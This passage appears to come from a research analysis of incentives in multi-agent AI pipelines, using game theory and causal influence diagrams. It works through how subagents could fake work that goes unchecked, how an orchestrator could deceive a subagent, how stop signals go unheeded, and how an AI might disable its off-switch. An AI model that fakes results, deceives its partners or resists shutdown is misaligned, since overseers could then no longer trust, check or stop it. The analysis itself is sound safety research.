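Influence can also run from the subagent to the orchestrator. Many orchestrators read a subagent's report and either accept it or send it back, and a developer may reward the subagent for acceptance. If $A$ is the verdict, the split graph contains the path

$$Y \to A \to U^S,$$

so it admits an instrumental control incentive for the subagent on the orchestrator's verdict. In the pooled merge, the verdict is part of the agent's own decision and there is nobody to persuade. If a fixed scoring program gives the verdict instead of the orchestrator, it is a tool, and the incentive is possible in both models unless the merge absorbs it.

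Whether this incentive helps the pipeline depends on what determines the verdict. Suppose a careful report is correct with probability 0.9 but takes effort that lowers the subagent's payoff by 0.1, while a quick one is correct with probability 0.6 and takes no effort. The subagent gains 1 if the orchestrator accepts its report. The orchestrator gains 1 by accepting a correct report, loses 2 by accepting an incorrect one, and gets 0 if it rejects. Its expected payoff from accepting is therefore 0.7 for a careful report and −0.2 for a quick one.

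The table compares an orchestrator that can tell careful reports from quick ones, an orchestrator that can't, and a frozen orchestrator that accepts any confidently worded report. Confident wording takes the subagent no extra effort. The results follow from the definitions, and those for the orchestrator that can tell the difference also assume subgame perfect play.

| Verdict responds to | Subagent's report | Verdict | Orchestrator's payoff | Subagent's payoff | Subagent's control incentive on the verdict | Subagent's value of control over the verdict |
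|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care taken | careful | accept | 0.7 | 0.9 | yes | 0.1 |
| Nothing in the report | quick | reject | 0 | 0 | no | 1 |
| Confident wording | quick, confident | accept | −0.2 | 1 | yes | 0 |

The subagent has a control incentive in both the best and the worst outcome for the orchestrator. If the verdict depends on how carefully the subagent works, the incentive is why it does good work. Its value of control is then 0.1, the effort it would save if the orchestrator accepted everything. If the verdict depends on how the report is worded, the same incentive leads the subagent to write confident reports that are wrong 40% of the time.

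When the orchestrator can't judge the report at all, the subagent has no control incentive. This doesn't improve the pipeline, because the subagent also has no reason to take care, so the orchestrator does best to reject every report.

In Pfeffer and Gal's terms, the subagent that works carefully to get its report accepted is engaged in manipulation. Its report affects the orchestrator's payoff, which changes the orchestrator's best verdict, and the verdict affects the subagent's payoff. The term describes these paths of influence and doesn't imply anything underhand.

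### What deception requires

The subagent that wins acceptance through careful work controls the verdict without misleading anyone, so a control incentive isn't enough for deception. Ward and colleagues give a definition that refers only to how the players behave, not to what they believe or intend. At a given Nash equilibrium, a sender has an incentive to deceive a target about a variable if the following conditions hold:

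1. The sender has an incentive to influence the target's decision. This means that some policy that isn't a best response for the sender would lead to a different decision by the target, whichever best responses the other players make to it.
2. The sender would have no such incentive, in any equilibrium, if the target could see the variable. Its influence therefore works only through what the target learns about the variable.
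3. The target acts differently from how it would act if it could see the variable.

An incentive that meets the first two conditions is an incentive to signal. The third condition separates deceptive signals from truthful ones. In case B, the orchestrator has an incentive to signal because it would lose influence over the report if the subagent could see whether the claim is true. But there is no deception, because the subagent reports the truth, just as it would if it could see for itself.

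The equilibrium with sound and doubtful claims meets all three conditions. If the orchestrator wrote 1 only for sound claims, the subagent would start rejecting doubtful ones, which satisfies the first condition. A subagent that could see which kind of claim it had would accept sound claims and reject all others whatever the brief said, so the orchestrator would have no influence over it. The actual subagent acts differently because it accepts doubtful claims. The orchestrator's control incentive and value of control were the same here as in case B, so those measures couldn't have detected the deception.

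By this definition, the orchestrator has no incentive to deceive in case D. The subagent ignores the brief, so every brief is a best response for the orchestrator, and the first condition fails. The orchestrator would still gain from misleading the subagent, but a misleading brief wouldn't work.

Ward and colleagues also prove that a target does best when the sender is truthful, provided the sender affects the target's payoff only through the target's own decision. This applies to the subagent facing doubtful claims, whose payoff would rise from 0.8 to 1 if the orchestrator wrote 1 only for sound claims.

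A sender can meet the definition without having an instrumental control incentive. A control incentive holds the partner's policy fixed, whereas the first condition above lets the other players adapt. The definition also doesn't require the target's decision to affect the sender's payoff. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, adapted from Paul Christiano, an AI predicts where a diamond is and earns 1 for giving precise coordinates that a human can't interpret. It would earn nothing for plainly stating that the diamond is in the vault or missing. The human has to say whether the diamond is still there, but can only guess. The AI has an incentive to deceive under their definition, although it gains nothing from the human's mistakes and has no control incentive on the human's answer.

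An orchestrator could deceive a subagent in the same way. If a developer rewarded the orchestrator for using a compressed notation that the subagent couldn't read, the subagent might act on a wrong guess about what the notation meant. A search for control paths would miss this problem because the orchestrator's reward wouldn't depend on the report.

Ward and colleagues suggest calling deception intentional if the influence comes from a control incentive and unintentional if it is a side effect. Hammond and colleagues adapt a definition of intention that could help make this distinction precise. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. If the subagent were certain to accept a doubtful claim, the orchestrator would do equally well with either brief, so it wrote 1 to get the claim accepted. If the human's answer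 about the diamond were fixed, the AI would still earn more by giving the coordinates, so it didn't intend the human's mistake.

The definition also covers an AI that withholds an intelligence report it has never read, since the human would act differently with the report. Ward and colleagues note that a definition based on honesty, meaning that a sender accurately signals what it has observed, would exclude this case. They warn that honesty gives weaker assurance, because a system could meet the standard by manipulating its own beliefs. An orchestrator in a pipeline could therefore pass an honesty test by not opening the documents that contradict its brief.

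## What information is worth when other components react to it

An orchestrator that leaves a document unopened gives up information it could have had without penalty. A single agent never gains by doing this. If it can see one more variable before deciding, it can still follow any of its old policies by ignoring the new variable. Its best available policy therefore can't get worse, so the value of information to a single agent is never negative.

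This argument assumes that the information is free and that the agent can ignore it. A real language model may be unable to ignore irrelevant text, but an agent that follows an optimal policy can. In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved the more general result that adding noise to an observation before the agent sees it can't raise the agent's best expected utility.

The same argument applies to a player in a game only if the other players don't change their policies in response. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) credits Abraham Neyman with showing in 1991 that information can't hurt a player if the others are unaware that the player has it. A player can therefore lose because others know it is informed, even though the information itself is useful.

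### Results from economics

*The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes what information is worth to one trader from what it is worth to everyone. A trader who learns future prices early can profit at other people's expense without increasing what the economy produces. If everyone learns the news before they have insured one another, they may all be worse off.

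For example, suppose exactly one of two farmers will lose their crop, and each is equally likely to be the one. A good crop is worth 100, a lost one is worth nothing, and each farmer's utility is the square root of what they end up with. If they agree in advance to share, each gets 50, for a utility of about 7.1. If a free, accurate public forecast reveals whose crop will fail before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. Each farmer then has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, so the forecast lowers expected utility to 5 for both.

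*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) describes a case in which two teams depend on a random number. Every decision maker does worse when all of them know the number exactly than when none of them knows anything about it.

Later work looked for conditions under which such losses can't happen. In *Positive value of information in games*, Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003) consider games in which one feasible combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. They prove that this combination is an equilibrium outcome, and that no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. As a partial converse, they prove that if the best feasible payoffs involve a trade-off between players, some game with those payoffs has a player who prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more.

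When all the components of a pipeline receive the same reward, whatever is best for one is best for all, so more information can't lower the payoff in the best equilibrium. It can still lower the payoff the pipeline actually gets if the components settle into a worse equilibrium afterwards.

Extra information also can't hurt the player who receives it when two players have exactly opposite interests. A player's equilibrium payoff is then the most it can guarantee whatever the opponent does, and an extra observation can't reduce that guarantee. Information can hurt its recipient when the players' interests partly align and partly conflict, as they often do when the components of a pipeline have separate rewards.

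### Checking a subagent's work

When an orchestrator can check a subagent's work, the subagent's reaction makes the information *more* valuable. The results in the following example are calculated from the definitions, not taken from a published analysis.

A subagent can do a task properly, which lowers its payoff by 0.2, or fake the result, which doesn't. It gains 1 if the orchestrator accepts the result. The orchestrator can accept the result unchecked, or check it, which lowers its own payoff by 0.1, and accept only real work. Accepting real work adds 1 to the orchestrator's payoff, accepting fake work subtracts 1, and rejecting work adds nothing. The orchestrator can't reject work without checking it, and the subagent doesn't know in advance whether the orchestrator will check.

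Neither player can follow a fixed rule in equilibrium. If the subagent always did real work, the orchestrator would stop checking, and the subagent would start faking it. If the subagent always faked it, the orchestrator would always check, and the subagent would do better by doing real work. So both have to randomise, and each will do so only if its two options have the same expected payoff.

Let $r$ be the probability that the work is real and $k$ the probability that the orchestrator checks it. Real work earns the subagent $1-0.2$, and fake work earns it 1 whenever there is no check. The orchestrator gets $r-(1-r)$ from accepting unchecked and $r-0.1$ from checking. Setting each player's two options equal gives

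$$1-0.2 = 1-k, \qquad 2r-1 = r-0.1,$$

so $k=0.2$ and $r=0.9$. The subagent fakes a tenth of its work, the orchestrator checks a fifth of it, and each earns 0.8 on average.

Now suppose the check becomes free. If the subagent's policy stays the same, the orchestrator checks everything, accepts the 90% that is real and earns 0.9. The fixed-partner value of the free check is therefore 0.1. If the subagent can adapt, it stops faking, because any faking would lead the orchestrator to check everything. The orchestrator then earns 1 in every equilibrium, so the re-solved value is 0.2. Half of that gain comes from catching fake work and half from the subagent no longer producing any.

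The table shows what happens at other prices.

| Price of a check | Work faked | Work checked | Orchestrator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30% | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.10 | 10% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 20% | 0.9 |
| 0 | none | at least 20% | 1 |

As long as a check uses some resources, the amount it uses doesn't affect how often the orchestrator checks. That rate depends on the resources the subagent needs to do real work. Reducing the resources a check uses makes the subagent fake work less often, but an engineer who looked only at the checking rate might conclude that nothing had changed.

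A merged model treats the worker and the checker as one agent. Checking has no value in this model because the agent already knows whether the work it did is real. Even if it forgot, it could have committed in advance to doing real work and then accepted the result unchecked. An analyst who used only the merged model would see no reason to build a checker.

Cheaper information about another player's choice doesn't always help the buyer. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) studies games in which one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's move before choosing. In one of them, a small amount of this information benefits the buyer, but once it becomes cheap enough, the other player switches to a safer move to avoid exploitation. The buyer then ends up with less than if no information had been for sale, and would do better if it could commit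 to not looking.

### A shared tool

Suppose two components use the same search tool, which becomes slower the more they use it. They choose usage levels $q_1$ and $q_2$, and component $i$ earns

$$q_i\,(1-q_1-q_2).$$

This is a Cournot duopoly, the standard economic model of two firms that choose how much to produce. If the components choose at the same time, each one's best response is half of what the other leaves, so $q_1=(1-q_2)/2$ and $q_2=(1-q_1)/2$. The solution is $q_1=q_2=1/3$, and each component earns $1/9$.

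Now let the second component see $q_1$ before it chooses. It still does best to use half of what is left. The first component can take this into account, so its payoff from using $q_1$ is now

$$q_1\left(1-q_1-\frac{1-q_1}{2}\right)=\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{2},$$

which is highest at $q_1=1/2$. The second component then uses $1/4$. The first earns $1/8$, up from $1/9$, but the second earns only $1/16$. The extra information costs the component that receives it $7/144$, or about 44% of its payoff.

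The fixed-partner value of the same information is 0. If the first component keeps using $1/3$, the second learns only what it could already predict and still chooses $1/3$. The merged value is also 0, because a single agent that sets both levels doesn't need to observe its own choice. It would keep total usage at $1/2$ and earn $1/4$. The separate components earn a total of $2/9$ without the observation and $3/16$ with it, so here the information also reduces their combined earnings.

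*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) uses the duopoly to explain why the second player can't ignore what it sees. The second component would earn more if it could commit to using $1/3$ whatever the first does. If the first component believed this, it would choose $1/3$ too, and both would earn $1/9$. That is a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on a threat that the second component wouldn't carry out. If the first component chose $q_1=1/2$, the second would earn $1/18$ by using $1/3$ but $1/16$ by cutting back to $1/4$, so the equilibrium isn't subgame perfect.

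The first component in a pipeline can learn to use more without being told that the second can see its usage. If both are training, the first will sometimes try a higher level, and it will earn more because the second cuts back in response. Training can then push the first towards $1/2$. If the second is frozen at $1/3$ and can't react, the first gains nothing by using more than $1/3$.

Bertschinger and colleagues also studied a version of the game in which the second player sees the first player's move through a noisy channel. Depending on how noisy the channel already is, a small improvement can help both players, hurt both, or help either one at the other's expense. The researchers followed a single equilibrium as the channel changed slightly, to avoid comparing unrelated equilibria.

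They also prove that, in almost any game, some small change to an information channel gives a player less information but a higher payoff, unless the analyst restricts which changes are allowed. This doesn't necessarily mean that losing useful information helps the player, because they measure information with a single number, such as the number of bits. A change that removes many useless bits and adds a few useful ones can count as a reduction. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz rejected such measures because the measures allow information to have negative value even for one agent acting alone. Blackwell's theorem avoids this problem by comparing an observation only with noisier versions of itself.

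Even information that both firms in a Cournot duopoly receive can help or hurt them. *The Value of Public Information in a Cournot Duopoly* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2002) gives sufficient conditions for each outcome when the firms have constant returns to scale.

### Information that another component receives

A player can also gain or lose when another player becomes better informed. In case D, the orchestrator earns 1 for every report of "true" and the subagent earns 1 for a correct report. Suppose developers let the subagent see whether the claim is true. The table compares the original version, where 30% of claims are true, with one where 70% are. The results again follow from the definitions.

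| Claims that are true | Orchestrator, subagent can't see truth | Orchestrator, subagent sees truth | Change for orchestrator | Change for subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

An uninformed subagent always gives the answer that is more often right, so learning the truth makes it report "true" more often in the first version and less often in the second. The orchestrator therefore has an incentive to share the source in the first version and withhold it in the second, as in the earlier revealing-denying example.

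The orchestrator gains or loses only if the subagent changes its policy in response to its new information. A merged agent with the orchestrator's objective would gain nothing from the same observation, because it would report "true" regardless of the facts.

*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies a "maven", an outsider who knows something relevant to a game but doesn't take part in it. The maven chooses what to tell the players, and the paper works out what the maven's information is worth from the set of outcomes that the maven can make the unique equilibrium in this way. A developer who decides what each component can read has similar power.

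A developer can also give the subagent partial information. In the version of case D where 30% of claims are true, the developer could install a fixed program that flags every true claim and 40% of the false ones. The program would flag 58% of all claims, and a flagged claim would be true with probability $0.3/0.58$, or about 0.52. The subagent would then do best to report "true" for every flagged claim and "false" for the rest.

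The orchestrator then earns 0.58, almost twice what it would earn if the subagent knew the truth. The subagent is right 72% of the time, only slightly more often than the 70% it would get with no information. This works only because the program follows a fixed rule. If the orchestrator chose the flags, the subagent would ignore them, as it ignores the briefs in case D.

### Messages inside the pipeline

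A pooled agent sees whether the claim is true and sets the report directly, so removing the brief wouldn't lower its payoff. When the components are separate players, the brief may be the only way to get information from the one that has it to the one that needs it. In case B, the players share a reward and the subagent follows the brief. If the subagent couldn't see the brief, it would report "false" every time and both payoffs would fall from 1 to 0.7, so the brief is worth 0.3 to each player.

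The factored merge gives the same value of 0.3, because its two calls don't have access to each other's inputs either. A message can therefore have value even if the components have identical goals and count as one agent.

A message has value to separate players only if they use it. In cases C and D, removing the brief changes neither payoff. Similarly, adding a brief to a shared-reward pipeline without one could be worth 0.3 or nothing, depending on whether the components use it.

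Messages can also help when no component starts with relevant information. Suppose two subagents each write half of a program and choose one of two interfaces. Each gets 1 if the interfaces match and 0 otherwise. A merged agent can settle on an interface in advance, so it gains nothing from passing the first call's choice to the second. Two separate players may both choose at random, which is an equilibrium, and they then match half the time. If the second can see the first's choice, they match every time, so the message is worth 0.5 to each. It is worth nothing if they already follow the same convention.

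The same kind of link hurt the component that received it in the shared-tool example. There, the first component gains whenever the second cuts back, so it has a reason to exploit the second's reaction. It has no such reason when choosing an interface, because neither player cares which interface they use as long as they both use the same one.

A subagent might also learn something before it reads the brief, for example from a quick search whose results the orchestrator can also see. The search informs the subagent directly but may make the brief less informative. Whitmeyer studies this problem in games where a message matters to its receiver only for the information it contains, and assumes the players reach the equilibrium that is best for the receiver.

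Under these assumptions, the early information never hurts the receiver if there are only two possible states of the world, as in the example pipeline, where a claim is either true or false. It also never hurts if the receiver has only two actions and the sender can send any message without directly lowering its own payoff. This is the case when a subagent accepts or rejects a claim after reading such a message. Whitmeyer shows that the receiver can lose when there are three states and three actions. The early information may then lead to an equilibrium in which the sender reveals so much less that the receiver would have been better off without it.

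### Equilibria lost when links are removed

Since players can ignore nonrequisite observations, an analyst may want to delete them to make a game easier to solve. Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, prove that every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, provided that each player has sufficient recall. But the original game may have equilibria that the reduced game lacks, including the one that is best for everyone.

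The example pipeline, with truth $X$, brief $M$ and report $Y$, can show this if the orchestrator's reward changes. The subagent still earns 1 for a correct report, but the orchestrator now earns 1 if the report matches the brief, whether or not either is correct. As before, 30% of claims are true.

In one equilibrium, the orchestrator writes the truth and the subagent copies it. Both earn 1, the most that either could get. But $X$ is nonrequisite for the orchestrator, because once it has chosen the brief, the truth has no further connection to its own reward:

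$$X \perp U^O \mid M.$$

Once the analyst deletes the link $X \to M$, the brief carries no information about the claim. The brief is then nonrequisite for the subagent too, so the analyst also deletes $M \to Y$. In the remaining game, the subagent always reports "false" and the orchestrator always writes 0. The orchestrator still earns 1, but the subagent earns only 0.7.

The test is right about the orchestrator. As long as the subagent copies the brief, the orchestrator earns 1 whether it writes the truth or always writes 0, so it has a best policy that ignores $X$. But if it switched to that policy, the subagent would have no reason to keep copying. Milch and Koller illustrate the same effect with a robot that knows which of two restaurants has better food but only wants to eat where a film star eats. The star, who only wants good food, can follow the robot. Removing the robot's knowledge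 of the food removes the equilibrium that suits them both.

If a factored merge added the two rewards, the test would keep the link. The subagent's reward depends on the truth, and in the merged model the agent that writes the brief also receives that reward, so $X$ would be requisite.

Deleting links one at a time can also remove too few. Suppose two components both see the run number, which affects their rewards only through what they do with it. Neither can safely ignore the number while the other might be using it, so the standard procedure keeps both links. Milch and Koller's alternative starts with no information links and adds back only those that a player would have a reason to use. If neither component sees the run number, giving it to just one of them doesn't help, so both links stay out.

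This smaller game can lose still more equilibria. Suppose the two components must agree on a format. If both use format A, the first earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both use format B, these payoffs are reversed, and if they disagree, both earn 0. If both see the run number, they can use A on odd runs and B on even ones, which gives each an average of 1.5. Without it, the only equilibria are always using A, always using B, and randomising separately, which gives each only $2/3$, so no equilibrium gives both components 1.5.

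Milch and Koller suggest that a better criterion would be whether *anyone* would care if a player ignored an observation, but they leave its formal definition to future work. In the pipeline with the obedient subagent, the orchestrator's payoff wouldn't change if it lost access to the truth, but the subagent's would fall by 0.3. Before deleting a nonrequisite link, an analyst can therefore work out what the observation is worth to the other players in the equilibrium the pipeline uses.

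## Which component has reason to respond to a signal

A stop signal can matter a great deal to a pipeline even if it is useless to the component that sees it. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers may want a system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button. In a pipeline, one component may watch the button while another does the work, so analysing the whole pipeline can reveal a response incentive that the working component lacks.

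### A stop signal

Suppose a subagent can continue or stop a task, such as a bulk edit of a database, and a stop signal is on 10% of the time. If the subagent continues, the pipeline's payoff is 1 when the signal is off and −5 when it is on. If the subagent stops, the payoff is 0. The numbers are invented, and the results follow from the definitions rather than from a published analysis.

A merged agent that sees the signal continues when it is off and stops when it is on, which earns 0.9 on average. An agent that can't see the signal does best by continuing every time, which earns $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, so the signal is worth 0.5. The merged agent that sees the signal has only one optimal policy, which depends on the signal, so it has a response incentive.

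If the subagent is instead a separate player that earns 1 for every task it completes, it always continues, and the pipeline earns 0.4. Showing it the signal changes nothing, because the signal doesn't affect its reward. Antos and Pfeffer call a decision "motivated" if, for some observations, two of the options give the player different expected payoffs. The subagent's decision is motivated, since continuing always earns it more than stopping, but it has no reason to respond to the signal.

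*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes incentives that developers can install in a running agent, similarly argues that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem. For example, a penalty that developers log on a dashboard but never use in training would not change the agent's behaviour.

### Giving the subagent a reason to stop

Suppose the orchestrator watches the signal $X$ and sends a message $M$, either "go" or "stop". The subagent sees $M$ and chooses $Y$. It still earns 1 for a completed task, but it now loses $c$ if it continues after a "stop". After a "stop", continuing therefore earns it $1-c$ and stopping earns it 0, so it is sure to stop only if $c$ is greater than 1. If $c$ is exactly 1, both choices are optimal and there is no response incentive.

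The threshold depends on what the task is worth to the subagent, not on the damage to the pipeline. A penalty of 1.1 is enough, even though continuing at the wrong time reduces the pipeline's payoff by 5.

The orchestrator also needs a reason to pass the signal on. The table covers the case where $c$ is greater than 1 and play is subgame perfect, so the subagent obeys every message. The orchestrator earns 0 when the subagent stops.

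| Orchestrator's payoff if the task continues, signal off | Signal on | Orchestrator's best messages | Orchestrator's response incentive | Pipeline earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | "stop" only when the signal is on | yes | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | always "go" | no | 0.4 |
| 0 | −5 | "stop" when the signal is on, either message when it is off | no | 0 to 0.9 |

In the first row, the orchestrator earns the same as the pipeline and relays the signal accurately. In the second, it earns 1 for every completed task, so it never sends "stop" and the subagent's penalty never applies. In the third, it loses from accidents but gains nothing from completed tasks, so one of its best policies is to send "stop" every time, which prevents all accidents but also means no task is completed.

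If the orchestrator earns 1 for a completed task but loses $h$ when the signal was on, it relays the signal only if $h$ is greater than 1. The pipeline's payoff corresponds to $h=6$. The subagent has a separate threshold, so a high penalty for the subagent won't make the orchestrator relay the signal if the orchestrator's $h$ is 1 or less.

### Obeying the message or caring about the signal

The penalty gives the subagent a reason to respond to the word "stop", but not to the signal itself. If the orchestrator sends "go" while the signal is on, the subagent continues, even if it can see the signal.

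A subagent that earned the pipeline's payoff would stop as soon as it saw the signal, without any message. If it couldn't see the signal, it would follow the orchestrator's messages only if they were reliable enough. Suppose the orchestrator sends the wrong message with probability $e$, whether the signal is on or off. Obeying then earns the subagent

$$0.9(1-e) - 5(0.1)e = 0.9 - 1.4e,$$

compared with 0.4 for ignoring the messages and always continuing. It should obey as long as $e$ is below $5/14$, or about 36%. When 10% of messages are wrong, half of the "stop" messages are false alarms, but obeying is still better because a wrong decision to continue costs so much more than a wrong decision to stop. A subagent with only the disobedience penalty would obey however unreliable the messages were.

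If both components earn the pipeline's payoff and only the orchestrator sees the signal, the subagent responds to the signal in some equilibria but not in others. In one of the others, as with the ignored brief in case C, the orchestrator's messages carry no information, the subagent continues regardless of them, and both components earn 0.4. If the subagent instead faces a penalty greater than 1 while the orchestrator earns the pipeline's payoff, the subagent responds in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

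In Antos and Pfeffer's terms, the orchestrator uses manipulation in the version with the penalty, because its message directly changes the subagent's payoff. In the version with the shared payoff, it uses signalling, because the message matters only for the information it reveals.

### When a response passes through several components

A signal can influence an action through other components only if every component on the route responds to its input. The acting component has an incentive to respond only if the last message on the route is also relevant to its own reward.

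These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. Suppose an alarm has three levels: green, amber and red. A monitor sends "normal" for green and "check" for amber or red. It sends "halt" only when a human operator orders it to. The subagent stops on "halt" and otherwise continues. The monitor responds to the alarm and the subagent responds to the monitor, but the alarm never affects what the subagent does. For a signal to affect the final action, each component has to respond to the differences that the previous one passes on.

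If we hold the orchestrator's policy fixed, we can apply the single-decision response test to the subagent. But the test doesn't check whether the orchestrator has any reason to use what it sees. As with control paths, the analyst therefore needs to check the inputs of every component on the route against that component's own utility. The stop signal can fail at either link:

$$X \perp U^O \mid M \qquad\text{or}\qquad M \perp U^S \mid Y.$$

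The first holds when the orchestrator's reward depends only on whether the subagent completes the task, and the second when the subagent's reward does. An orchestrator that loses reward from accidents but gains none from finished work can send "stop" every time. This problem isn't visible in the graph, because the orchestrator's reward still depends on the signal and so the link passes the test.

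The acting component can also have a response incentive when the relay has none. Suppose the orchestrator receives the same reward whatever happens. Every message policy is then optimal for it, including an accurate one. If it relays the signal accurately and the subagent's penalty is greater than 1, the subagent has to respond to the signal. Such a pipeline would pass a test of its stop signal, but nothing in the orchestrator's reward would keep it relaying the signal through further training. Pruning links as Milch and Koller do would remove this equilibrium from the analysis.

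### A protected attribute passed on in a summary

Sometimes a response is exactly what designers want to avoid. A decision is *counterfactually fair* with respect to an attribute such as race or gender if changing a person's attribute, along with everything the attribute affects, would not have changed the decision. Everitt and colleagues use a definition from Kusner and colleagues, which requires

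$$\Pr_\pi\big(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a\big) = \Pr_\pi\big(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a\big)$$

for every decision $d$, every set of observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ and every pair of attribute values $a$ and $a'$, as long as those observations can occur together with $a$.

Every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to a sensitive attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. If some optimal policy is fair, then for any observations, the decisions it might make are the same ones it might have made had the attribute been different. A policy that always picks the first of these decisions in some fixed order is still optimal and never responds to the attribute, so there is no response incentive. Conversely, if there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never responds to the attribute, and that policy is fair by definition.

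The theorem covers models with one decision. It applies to a component of a pipeline once we fix the policies of the others.

Suppose a summariser reads job applications and a ranker sees only its summaries. The applicants come from two groups of equal size, and 60% of each group are skilled. In the past, recruiters described skilled applicants from group 1 as "strong" and everyone else as "weak". The developers reward the summariser for matching those descriptions. The ranker earns 1 for shortlisting a skilled applicant or rejecting an unskilled one.

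Every applicant with a "strong" summary is skilled, but only $0.3/0.7$, or 43%, of those with a "weak" summary are. The ranker's only optimal policy is therefore to shortlist the "strong" applicants and reject the "weak" ones. This policy makes the right decision 70% of the time, but rejects every skilled applicant from group 2, all of whom it would have shortlisted had they been in group 1. The ranker therefore has a response incentive on group, although it is never given anyone's group and its reward depends only on skill.

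A merged agent with the ranker's reward would see each applicant's skill and shortlist the skilled ones. Once it knows an applicant's skill, the applicant's group gives it no more information about the reward, so the graph of the pooled merge rules out a response incentive on group for any choice of numbers. The merged analysis is correct for an agent that can read the applications itself, which this ranker can't do.

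The opposite error is possible too. Suppose the ranker is rewarded for matching past shortlists, which contained only the "strong" applicants, and the summariser reports only skill. A merged agent would use group to predict the old shortlists, but the ranker can't, because the summaries no longer depend on group. The table gives all four combinations.

| Ranker's reward depends on | Summary reports | Response incentive on group, merged agent | Response incentive on group, ranker |
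|---|---|---|---|
| skill | skill | no | no |
| skill | recruiters' descriptions | no | yes |
| past shortlists | skill | yes | no |
| past shortlists | recruiters' descriptions | yes | yes |

In this example, the merged result depends on the ranker's reward, and the ranker's own result depends on what the summariser passes on. An auditor who checks only the ranker's reward and list of inputs would miss the problem in the second row.

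Hiding group from the ranker doesn't help in that row. If the ranker could see group as well as the summary, it would shortlist everyone in group 2, because 60% of that group's "weak" applicants are skilled, and its accuracy would rise from 70% to 80%. Skilled applicants from group 2 would no longer be rejected, but the policy would still be counterfactually unfair, because it would shortlist unskilled applicants from group 2 and reject those from group 1.

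The result also depends on how the analyst draws the summary. If the summary lists skill and group as separate entries, a ranker rewarded for skill can use the skill entry and ignore group. A graph with a single node for the whole summary would still admit a response incentive on group, but a graph with one node for each entry would rule it out, provided group does not affect skill.

Some people think a model can respond to a protected attribute without being unfair. Carey and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts car accidents from a driver's address, in a setting where race affects where people live. The model therefore has a response incentive on race even though race is not an input. Some would argue that using address is still reasonable. Path-specific definitions of fairness allow for this by counting only effects along certain paths as unfair, but Carey and colleagues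 leave a matching version of the response incentive to future work. To apply such a definition to a pipeline, an analyst would need to know why the summariser chose its words and how the ranker used them.

### A human who knows the goal and a robot that doesn't

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The human knows what the reward depends on, and the robot has to work it out from what the human does. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn from the human's actions, even though neither is rewarded separately for doing so.

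In one example, the human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and only the human knows $\theta$.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot took this as a preference for paperclips and made 90, the total would be 47.84. If the human made one paperclip and one staple, and the robot followed with 50 of each, the total would be 51. The human gives up 0.04 in the value of its own output to send a more useful signal.

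In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose, the human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it. They consider it crucial to make the human a player, because a human treated as part of the environment, as in an earlier model, has no incentive to teach. For the same reason, an analyst who replaces an orchestrator with a fixed rule can study how a subagent responds to the orchestrator's messages, but not why the orchestrator sends them.

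The game can also provably be represented as a single-agent problem. In that problem, a coordinator sees what both players see and gives each a rule. The human's rule turns private knowledge of the reward into an action. In the terms used here, this is a factored merge, because it doesn't let the robot see what only the human knows. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that gets the same total reward. At least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about the reward.

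The players may not actually choose this best pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a real system also has to deal with coordination problems, such as the human and the robot expecting different codes.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is also the assistance game in which Hammond and colleagues found that the robot can have a response incentive on the human's preferences. In their three-step diagram, the incentive depends on the path

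$$P^H \to A_2^H \to A_2^R,$$

from the human's preferences through the human's second action to the robot's. They describe the human's action as already taken. But it still has to depend on the preferences for the path to carry any information, so the analyst should fix the human's policy rather than one particular action.

Both conditions for a relayed response can hold here because the human and the robot share a reward. This gives the human a reason to act on the preferences and the robot a reason to act on what the human does. If the robot instead earned a reward of 1 for every finished task, it would have no more reason to respond than the subagent that ignores the stop signal.

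Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that misalignment in AI, unlike in economics, arises entirely because the principal knows something the agent doesn't. If developers could describe the right reward, they could program it in. This argument doesn't explain the subagent that earns 1 per task, because its developers may know exactly what the pipeline should achieve and still train the subagent on something simpler.

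*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies a shared reward to shutdown. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot has an incentive to let the human switch it off if it is uncertain what the human wants and the human is at least somewhat rational.

In the stop-signal example, whether the subagent has reason to wait for the orchestrator depends on its reward. Suppose the subagent can't see the signal, but the orchestrator can and relays it accurately. If the subagent receives the pipeline's payoff, it gets 0.4 by acting at once, 0 by switching itself off and 0.9 by waiting for the orchestrator's decision, so it waits. If it instead receives 1 for every completed task, with no penalty, it gets 1 by acting at once and 0.9 by waiting, so it acts at once.

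*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when an AI and a human share a reward but each knows something the other doesn't, the AI may have an incentive to disable its off-switch, even if the human is perfectly rational.

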